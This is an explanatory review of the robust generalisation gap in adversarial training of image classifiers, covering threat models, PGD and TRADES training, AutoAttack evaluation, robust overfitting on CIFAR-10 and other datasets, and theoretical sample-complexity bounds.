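# The robust generalisation gap in adversarial training, and how network architecture affects it

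## What are adversarial training and the robust generalisation gap?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An ordinary image classifier can identify a photograph correctly but misclassify a copy that looks the same to a person. A copy altered on purpose, within a stated limit, to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. At every step of adversarial training, the training program alters the inputs in this way and trains the network to give the altered versions their correct labels.

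Networks trained this way withstand attacks far better than ordinary networks, but they withstand attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new images. This difference is the robust generalisation gap. They also withstand the kind of attack they trained against better than other kinds, and the literature uses "robust generalisation" for both problems. Researchers disagree about what causes these problems and how much the network's design matters. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and much of it from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

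### Adversarial examples and threat models

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a small network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

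The limit of 0.3 is part of that result. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace a 3 with an 8, and a classifier should then label the image an 8. Researchers therefore state a threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the set of all valid images whose distance from the original is at most ε (epsilon), called the budget. Most work also assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's architecture and weights.

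The distance is usually one of three norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, under the l-infinity norm, an attacker can move a pixel value of 0.50 anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531, and can move every other value in the image just as far at the same time. Under the l2 norm, the attacker can still move that value to 0.531, but then can't change anything else. If the attacker instead spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), each value moves by less than 0.0006 under the l2 norm and about 0.00001 under the l1 norm.

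So a budget means little without its norm, and researchers set larger budgets for l2 attacks. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used 8/255 for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and 128/255 for l2 attacks. An attacker who uses the whole l2 budget on our one pixel value can change it from 0.50 to pure black or pure white.

### The training objective and one training step

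Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average. For a training set of n images, the objective of Mądry and colleagues comes to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

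Here xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ its label, δᵢ the perturbation added to it, and 𝒮 the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause for each image. The outer minimum is over the network's weights, which are chosen to make the average of these highest losses as low as possible. The paper states the objective as an average, 𝔼, over the whole distribution that images come from, but training can only average over the n images available.

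Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace adversarial training to work from 2014 that mixed clean and adversarial examples in training, and they credit a 2015 paper with the first min-max formulation. Mądry and colleagues later supplied an attack strong enough to make the inner maximisation problem worth solving, and their method became standard.

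That attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size, so PGD approximates it by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function keeps only that direction, α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the allowed set. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that broke the MNIST network, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

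Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. In each training step, the program draws a batch of 128 images and gives each a random perturbation within the budget. Suppose our pixel of 0.50 starts at +3/255 and making it brighter raises the loss. Two attack steps take it to +5/255 and then +7/255. The next would take it to +9/255, so the projection cuts it back to the limit of +8/255, a value of 0.531. The attack changes all the other pixels by the same rule at the same time, while the weights stay fixed. After ten attack steps, the program computes the loss on the attacked images with their true labels and updates the weights to reduce it. The next time the same image is drawn, the weights have changed, and the attack starts again from a new random perturbation.

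It isn't obvious that this last update is right, since the attack depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input gives a direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem motivates the update but doesn't prove it correct. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images did fall steadily. The method takes more computing time, because ten attack steps add ten forward and backward passes through the network to each weight update.

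A common variant changes the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a network makes under attack into two parts: images that it gets wrong even without an attack, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an allowed perturbation pushes them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. Bai and colleagues give the version for many classes:

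$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \max_{x'\in \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)} L(f(x), f(x'))/\lambda\right]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the network's prediction f(x) on the clean image and its prediction f(x′) on an attacked one, regardless of the true label. A smaller λ puts more weight on robustness. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes how this works in practice. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and a few PGD steps find an x′ that makes it large.

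### Why the attack used for testing matters

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and a stronger attack lowers it. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty, with the same budget for all three attacks.

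More steps don't always make PGD stronger, because Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size it soon stops making progress. They also found that the usual cross-entropy loss can make a network seem more robust than it is. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any classification. One CIFAR-10 defence had 79.67% robust accuracy against an improved PGD attack that used cross-entropy, but 40.22% against a set of attacks that included other losses and methods.

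That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and uses cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm with a loss that doesn't change when someone rescales the output scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients.

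An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every network, so researchers can't tune the test badly for their own defence, whether by accident or on purpose. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published models without random components, and 48 had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Thirteen of them dropped by more than ten percentage points. One defence fell from 31.4% to zero, while the network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

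Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and didn't claim it was unbeatable. It has since become the default, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the standard protocol. Robust accuracies measured only with PGD deserve some suspicion, especially when the defence is unusual.

### The two gaps

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define robust training error as the share of training examples for which some allowed perturbation causes a mistake. Robust test error is the same quantity for fresh examples from the same distribution. The robust generalisation gap is the difference between the two or, put in terms of accuracy,

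$$\text{robust accuracy on training examples} - \text{robust accuracy on unseen test examples}$$

with the same attack on both sides. The unseen-attack gap uses test examples only. It is robust accuracy under the training attack minus robust accuracy under a type of attack that the network did not train against, such as one with a different norm.

The figures below are invented, and round, to show the arithmetic. The adversarially trained network trained against l-infinity PGD.

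| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, test images | 95% | 85% |
| l-infinity PGD, training images | 0% | 90% |
| l-infinity PGD, test images | 0% | 50% |
| l2 PGD, test images | 0% | 20% |

The adversarially trained network has a robust generalisation gap of 90 − 50 = 40 points and an unseen-attack gap of 50 − 20 = 30 points. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under both attacks, is at most 20%, and is lower if the training attack succeeds on any image where the unseen attack fails.

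Measuring training and test accuracy under different attacks distorts the gap. If AutoAttack lowered the 50% test accuracy to 46%, subtracting that from the 90% training accuracy under PGD would give a gap of 44 points instead of 40. Some of the extra 4 points would come from the stronger attack rather than from the new images.

Clean test accuracy minus robust test accuracy, which is 85 − 50 = 35 points in the table, is easily mistaken for the robust generalisation gap, but it is a different quantity. Li and Li give a real example on CIFAR-10, with clean test accuracy above 80% and robust test accuracy near 50%. A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows how the two quantities differ. The inputs are points on a line, and the correct label flips at every interval of length ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a clean error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because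 an attacker can always move a point into the neighbouring interval. Its robust generalisation gap is still zero, because it fails under attack on training points and new points alike. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without the attack, so its clean and robust accuracy are equal.

Catastrophic overfitting is different again. Because PGD is slow, some researchers train with one-step attacks such as FGSM, and in that setting robustness can collapse suddenly. The network still withstands the one-step attack but has almost no defence against PGD. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, shows a run with a budget of 16/255 in which this happened at the ninth epoch, or pass through the training data. Rice and colleagues give a practical way to tell: a PGD attack on a batch of training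 images exposes catastrophic overfitting at once, since the network has learned to beat only a weak attack. It can't expose robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training, because robust accuracy on the training images is still going up. When they cut the FGSM step size from 10/255 to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting disappeared and robust overfitting remained. (Some authors, Li and Li among them, also use "robust overfitting" as a name for the gap itself.)

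### In what sense adversarial training widens the gap

Adversarial training improves robust accuracy on new images, even though papers often state that it produces or widens the robust generalisation gap. In the table, an ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy on either training or test images, so its gap is close to zero. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy from 0% to 90% on the training images and from 0% to 50% on the test images. The gap grows to 40 points because accuracy rises more on the training images than on the test images.

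A small gap is therefore not good in itself. Li and Li note that a network that guesses at random has no robust gap. A remedy that lowered robust training accuracy from 90% to 70% and left robust test accuracy at 50% would halve the gap without improving robustness on test data. Anyone who claims to have narrowed the gap should also report robust test accuracy.

### The main kinds of network

The min-max objective applies to any network that has gradients, and researchers have used it with three main families of image classifier.

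A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters.

A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network with shortcuts, which let each block of layers compute a correction and add it to the block's input. The shortcuts make networks with dozens or hundreds of layers practical to train. Much of the research on adversarial training uses two versions, the 18-layer ResNet-18 and the Wide ResNet, which has many more filters in each layer.

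A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update every patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and the network computes new weights for each image. Distant parts of an image can therefore affect each other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network connects them only over many layers.

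## How large is the gap, and when in training does it open?

On CIFAR-10, the robust generalisation gap widens sharply soon after the first cut in the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. Rice and colleagues showed this in a study of overfitting presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. Researchers usually continue ordinary training for as long as they can because test error tends to keep falling, but continuing adversarial training past a certain point makes the network less robust on new images.

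The main experiment repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, using a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 (ten times as many filters as the basic version). Training ran for 200 epochs with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate drop, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling.

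Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes). In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error at any epoch and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best | Final | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
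| SVHN | l-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | l2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | l2, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

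These figures measure robust overfitting, the late loss of test robustness. Calculating the gap also requires the robust training error at both checkpoints (saved copies of the network), which the paper plots without giving numbers. But it reports that robust training error was lower at the end than at the best checkpoint for every width of Wide ResNet tested on CIFAR-10. Since training error fell while test error rose by 8.2 points, the gap must have grown by more than that between the two checkpoints.

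The ImageNet rows deserve less weight. Rice and colleagues continued training networks that others had released, and the results were noisy, with a standard deviation of almost nine points in the final l-infinity figure. Clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5% in the l-infinity case, so the network was getting worse at the task in general. The paper also gives the l2 budget for ImageNet inconsistently, as 76/255, 128/255 and 3. On CIFAR-10, clean error under l-infinity training improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, but robustness declined.

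*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) looked at which images account for such a decline by identifying the test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly under a 20-step PGD attack at its best checkpoint but misclassified under the same attack at its last. The network could still recognise the unaltered images and had lost only the margin that protected them from attack.

### The learning rate as a trigger

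The decline on CIFAR-10 starts soon after the learning rate drops, but robust overfitting still occurred when Rice and colleagues tried several gentler schedules on a ResNet-18. One took 0.01 off the rate every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs. Others lowered it linearly or along a cosine curve, and a cyclic schedule raised it to 0.2 before bringing it back to zero. These schedules made the error curves smoother, but none reached as low an error as the abrupt drop did at its best. Dropping the rate abruptly to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best robust error only from 46.7% to 46.0%, and the decline still followed.

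Robust overfitting can begin without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust test performance began to decline before any drop, after the ninth epoch in the l2 case. The l-infinity ImageNet network deteriorated while the learning rate was held at 0.001. Rice and colleagues infer that robust overfitting sets in once the learning rate is below some threshold. If so, the first drop matters on CIFAR-10 because it takes the rate below that threshold.

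*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) tracked robust accuracy on training and test images during CIFAR-10 training with l-infinity perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. The late decline in robust test accuracy was more severe at larger budgets and fairly mild at 2/255.

A short enough schedule ends before robust overfitting sets in. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 50 epochs on a cyclic schedule, robust test error finished at 53.2%, about as good as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). Robust overfitting came back if they trained for too many epochs, though the network didn't learn enough with too few. Two papers can therefore report quite different gaps for the same method just because one used a longer period of training at a low learning rate.

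### Larger networks and double descent

In ordinary training, a deep network's test error often falls as the network grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit its training set, and then falls again. This curve is called double descent, and it is a common justification for using very large networks. It conflicts with the classical statistical view that too much capacity causes overfitting, which would also be the classical explanation for robust overfitting.

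Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 and found that robust test error also shows double descent. The second descent began at a width factor of about 5, well below the width needed to fit all the attacked training images. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error during training from 43.2% to 41.8%, and the robust error at the end of training from 51.4% to 48.8%.

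The wider network was better at both checkpoints, but lost 7.0 points between them. So extra width improves test robustness and extra training time reduces it, even though both help a network fit its training set. Double descent explains why a larger network can do better, but not why a network of any given size gets worse with more training.

### Standard remedies for overfitting

Early stopping means keeping a version of the network from before test performance declines. Rice and colleagues compared it with five other remedies on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and the best setting they found for each. All figures are test errors.

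| Remedy | Best robust error | Final robust error | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| l1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.9% |
| l2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2% | 47.1% | 23.0% |

For early stopping, the "final" figures belong to the checkpoint that a validation set picked out. (An appendix gives the final robust error for the l2 penalty as 51.4%, but the rise of 8.8 points printed beside it fits 55.2%.)

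The l1 and l2 penalties add a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights. Weak penalties did not prevent robust overfitting. Strong ones removed both the overfitting and the gap, since training and test curves coincided, but robust test error ended up higher, so the gap alone is not enough to judge a network.

Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Cutout worked best with squares 14 pixels wide, nearly half the width of a CIFAR-10 image, and reduced the late rise to 2.1 points. Mixup largely stopped the steady rise but made the error fluctuate from epoch to epoch. Neither method combined with early stopping did noticeably better than early stopping alone.

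Semi-supervised training gave the only clear improvement in the comparison, with a robust test error of 40.2% at its best checkpoint. An ordinary classifier labelled 500,000 extra images, and each training batch drew half its images from these and half from CIFAR-10. The smoothed error curve stayed fairly flat, with no severe robust overfitting. But robust test error still varied by almost ten points after training error had settled, so the final average was no better than early stopping.

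Early stopping lowers clean accuracy. The early-stopped network misclassified 18.2% of unaltered test images, compared with 16.8% for the fully trained network with cutout.

### Why early stopping matched the newer algorithms

The published robust test error of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which researchers generally saw as a substantial advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues reran the public TRADES code on the longer schedule of Mądry and colleagues. Robust test error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training, so TRADES suffers from robust overfitting too. Its published result came from an early checkpoint, as the public code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after its first learning-rate drop.

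Plain PGD training did at least as well when given the same advantage. Its best checkpoint had a robust test error of 42.3% with the architecture and 20-step attack that the TRADES paper used. Rice and colleagues measured 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES under their own, slightly stronger attack.

Differences in when training stops can account for most of an apparent gap between methods. The best TRADES checkpoint has a robust error of 45.0%, which is 6.4 points lower than the 51.4% for PGD training at the end of its run. If both stop at their best checkpoints, PGD training is ahead by 1.8 points, and if both run to the end, TRADES is ahead by 0.8.

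Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. The TRADES rerun directly supports this for only one algorithm, but an outside test supports the broader claim. In April 2020, Rice and colleagues noted that their early-stopped PGD network ranked fifth among CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack evaluation, and first among those that used no extra data. A weak test attack therefore doesn't explain the result.

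### How to measure the gap

Measuring the gap requires running the same attack, with the same budget and number of steps, on training and test images, using one fixed copy of the network. The running accuracy in a training log is only a rough substitute, because the weights change during the epoch.

The attack used to measure the gap also has to be strong enough to expose catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), an FGSM-trained network's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Measuring the gap with FGSM alone would have missed this collapse.

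Researchers should choose the checkpoint using a validation set of labelled images kept out of both training and the final test. A 200-epoch run produces 200 networks, and each one's test score depends partly on chance. Picking the highest test score favours lucky networks as well as good ones, and the luck won't carry over to new images. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) still uses test scores, defining its "best" figure as the highest robust test accuracy reached during training.

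Selecting a checkpoint by its test error does little harm when the error curve is smooth. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images to choose when to stop, robust test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error. But 0.2 points can matter when methods are close. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares its method, RPAT++, with the earlier ReBAT. Under AutoAttack, RPAT++ leads by 0.28 points at the best checkpoints (51.00% to 50.72%), but by only 0.01 points at the end of training (50.71% to 50.70%).

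That is a good reason to report best and final figures side by side. The best figure is the robustness available by stopping at the right time, and the difference between the two is the robustness lost by training past that point. A paper about the gap should also report robust training accuracy at both points.

AutoAttack then serves as a check on the test figure. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a fast training method with 51.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack with the same budget. AutoAttack is too slow to run at every epoch. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses a sensible compromise, running PGD on a validation set after each epoch to decide when to stop and AutoAttack on the finished network.

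### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Rice and colleagues' figures describe the training recipes of 2020, but robust accuracy still declines late in plain PGD training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which chose checkpoints using a validation set, reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD of 46.74% at the best checkpoint and 39.90% at the last. Some newer methods nearly eliminate this decline, and ReBAT's AutoAttack accuracy falls by only 0.02 points. But stable test accuracy doesn't establish that the gap is small, because training accuracy may still be much higher.

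Luo and colleagues measured the gap directly in 2026, using ten-step PGD on both training and test images. They compared eight methods on a Wide ResNet with the same depth and width as the one in Rice and colleagues' main experiment. The table gives the methods with the smallest and largest gaps on each dataset, plus one more for CIFAR-10. HICAT, Luo and colleagues' own method, is meant to stop the network from relying on misleading backgrounds. AWP perturbs the weights during training, CFA adjusts training separately for each class, and SGLR softens the labels. Each training accuracy in the table is the reported test accuracy plus the reported gap.

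| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Method | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap in points | AutoAttack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | HICAT | 64.73% | 61.87% | 2.86 | 54.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AWP | 64.70% | 57.80% | 6.90 | 51.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CFA | 68.23% | 57.87% | 10.36 | 51.85% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | HICAT | 40.41% | 37.29% | 3.12 | 31.24% |
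| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | SGLR | 49.10% | 33.43% | 15.67 | 28.50% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | HICAT | 56.63% | 47.91% | 8.72 | 42.85% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | SGLR | 64.24% | 44.52% | 19.72 | 39.47% |

AWP's gap on CIFAR-10 is about 3.5 points smaller than CFA's, but only because AWP is less accurate on training images. The two are equally robust on test images under both attacks. HICAT's gap is about four points smaller than AWP's with the same training accuracy, so all of that difference is extra robustness on test images. This comparison comes from the paper that proposed HICAT, so an independent replication would be useful.

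These gaps aren't directly comparable with the 2020 results. Luo and colleagues left plain PGD training out of their comparison, and they trained their CIFAR networks for 100 epochs, lowering the learning rate at epochs 80 and 90. Their networks spent 20 epochs at a reduced rate, compared with 100 for Rice and colleagues' networks, so robust overfitting had much less time to develop.

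## Why does learning robustness need more data than learning accuracy?

Early stopping limits the damage from training too long, but it doesn't explain why a gap opens. One statistical explanation is that a training set large enough to teach a network to classify clean images may be too small to teach it to withstand attacks.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) begins with two adversarial training runs. On MNIST, a convolutional network reached about 90% robust test accuracy, and its robust training accuracy was only slightly higher. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, about 50 points lower. It still classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so it was mainly its robustness that failed to generalise.

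Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. SVHN is the most informative of the three because it has over 600,000 training images, enough to show where the accuracy curves flatten. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

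Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, where they trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network without shortcuts, on parts of CIFAR-100. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 images raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training from 32% to 62%, but the robust accuracy of adversarial training only from 12% to 21%.

Curves like these describe particular training methods, and a better method might need fewer images. To find out whether some of the extra data is needed whatever the method, Schmidt and colleagues studied a problem simple enough to solve on paper.

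### A case where one example is enough for accuracy

In the Gaussian model, each example x is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. Examples labelled +1 scatter around a fixed point μ, and examples labelled −1 scatter around −μ. A typical coordinate of μ has size 1, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ equal to a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to add up weak evidence from all the coordinates.

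A linear classifier does this by computing w·x, the weighted sum of the coordinates, and predicting its sign. Suppose its weights w are a single training example multiplied by its label. On a new example, the signal adds up to about μ·μ = d. The main noise term is typically about σ²√d, which is also proportional to d, but with a constant that shrinks as the noise decreases. If the noise is low enough, the signal exceeds this term, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that one training example gives an error of at most 1%.

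An l-infinity attacker can move every coordinate by up to ε. To do the most harm, the attacker moves each one in whichever direction lowers y(w·x), which takes away ε|wⱼ| for coordinate j. The total loss is ε times the l1 norm of w, so the worst-case margin is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x) - \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

A linear classifier withstands the attack only if its margin is still positive afterwards. With weights (3, −1), an example (1, 1) and a label of +1, the margin before the attack is 2. An attack that can change each input by up to 0.6 can reduce the margin by 0.6 × (3 + 1) = 2.4, to −0.4, so the classifier gets the example wrong.

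This formula explains why one example is no longer enough. Weights copied from a single example are mostly noise, each about σ in size, so their l1 norm is roughly σd. On a clean example the noise largely cancels out, because each noisy weight is as likely to help as to hurt, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. The attack removes about εσd from a signal of d, so it is harmless only if ε is well below 1/σ.

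Averaging n examples keeps the signal and shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The damage from that noise falls to about εσd/√n, and keeping it below a fixed fraction of d takes a number of examples proportional to ε²σ², or ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this rate is sufficient for budgets up to 1/4. For a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs more examples than standard learning, by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, but robust learning on CIFAR-10 may not need 55 times as many images, because the theorem doesn't specify its constants and photographs don't follow the Gaussian model.

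### Why a better algorithm can't avoid the cost

The calculation above applies to one simple classifier, but Schmidt and colleagues also prove a limit for every learning algorithm. If μ is random and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is almost 50%, about the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The proof constructs an attack from the training data alone. The training examples give a best estimate m of the unknown μ. Given only these examples, new cases labelled +1 should scatter around m and those labelled −1 around −m, with the same spread. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract m from every new positive case and add it to every new negative one. Both classes then scatter around zero in the same way, so no classifier can separate them. With too few training examples, every coordinate of m stays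 close enough to zero to keep this attack within the limit ε.

More computing power or a larger network therefore can't help in the Gaussian model. The same shift fools every classifier, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use. This may not hold for natural images, and Schmidt and colleagues only conjecture that a shortage of data explains part of the difficulty on CIFAR-10.

How much extra data robustness needs depends on the data distribution, as their other model shows. In this Bernoulli model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples (ignoring a logarithm) to be robust, even to small perturbations. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs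 only one example to be robust.

MNIST digits are close to this case because most of their pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with fixed filters that output zero for any pixel below a threshold, the network needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust. The original network could have learned these filters, so fixing them only reduced its capacity. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A change in architecture can thus reduce the data needed for robustness, at least when it suits the data as well as thresholding suits MNIST.

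### A bound for linear classifiers

The Gaussian result depends on a specific distribution. For any distribution, we can instead measure how easily a class of functions fits chance patterns in the training set. Rademacher complexity does this by attaching random signs to the training examples and computing how well, on average, the best function in the class can match them. Under a standard theorem, with high probability, the test loss of every function in the class exceeds its training loss by at most a multiple of this complexity, plus a small term that shrinks as 1/√n.

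Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, applied this to the worst-case margin. Consider all linear classifiers whose weights have an lp norm of at most Θ, where p = 1 gives the l1 norm and p = 2 the l2 norm. Under an l-infinity attack, they prove that

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{attacked}} \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

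The extra term comes from the ε‖w‖₁ that the attack subtracts from every margin. When these n equal amounts are given random signs, most cancel and about √n remain, so dividing by n gives the factor 1/√n. The factor Θd^(1−1/p) is the largest l1 norm that the cap allows, reached when all the weights have the same size. Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches up to a constant, so the extra term reflects a real increase in complexity rather than a loose upper bound.

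CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072 input dimensions and n = 50,000 training images. For ε = 8/255, a cap on the l2 norm gives an extra term of 0.0314 × 55.4/223.6 × Θ, or about 0.0078Θ. With a cap on the l1 norm, the term doesn't depend on the dimension and is about 0.00014Θ.

Θ is a different quantity under an l1 cap than under an l2 cap, so the l1 cap doesn't necessarily make the problem 55 times easier. If all 3,072 weights have the same size and the l2 norm is 1, the l1 norm is 55.4, and both formulas give 0.0078. The l1 version gives a smaller number only when a few large weights dominate, as in the extreme case of a single non-zero weight, where both norms are equal. Later work uses this result to argue that sparse weights help transformers. These figures are in the units of the classifier's output score, not percentage points of accuracy.

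The dimension factor also depends on the attack. An l2 attacker lowers the margin by ε times the l2 norm of w, so when that norm is capped, the extra term is εΘ/√n regardless of dimension. At the usual l2 budget of 128/255, the term is about 0.0022Θ.

Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST, using linear classifiers and only 1,000 training images to make the gap easy to see. A stronger l1 penalty on the weights narrowed the gap, both for these classifiers and for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. However, narrowing the gap may not improve robust test accuracy. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, strong l1 penalties closed the gap but left robust test error higher than early stopping did.

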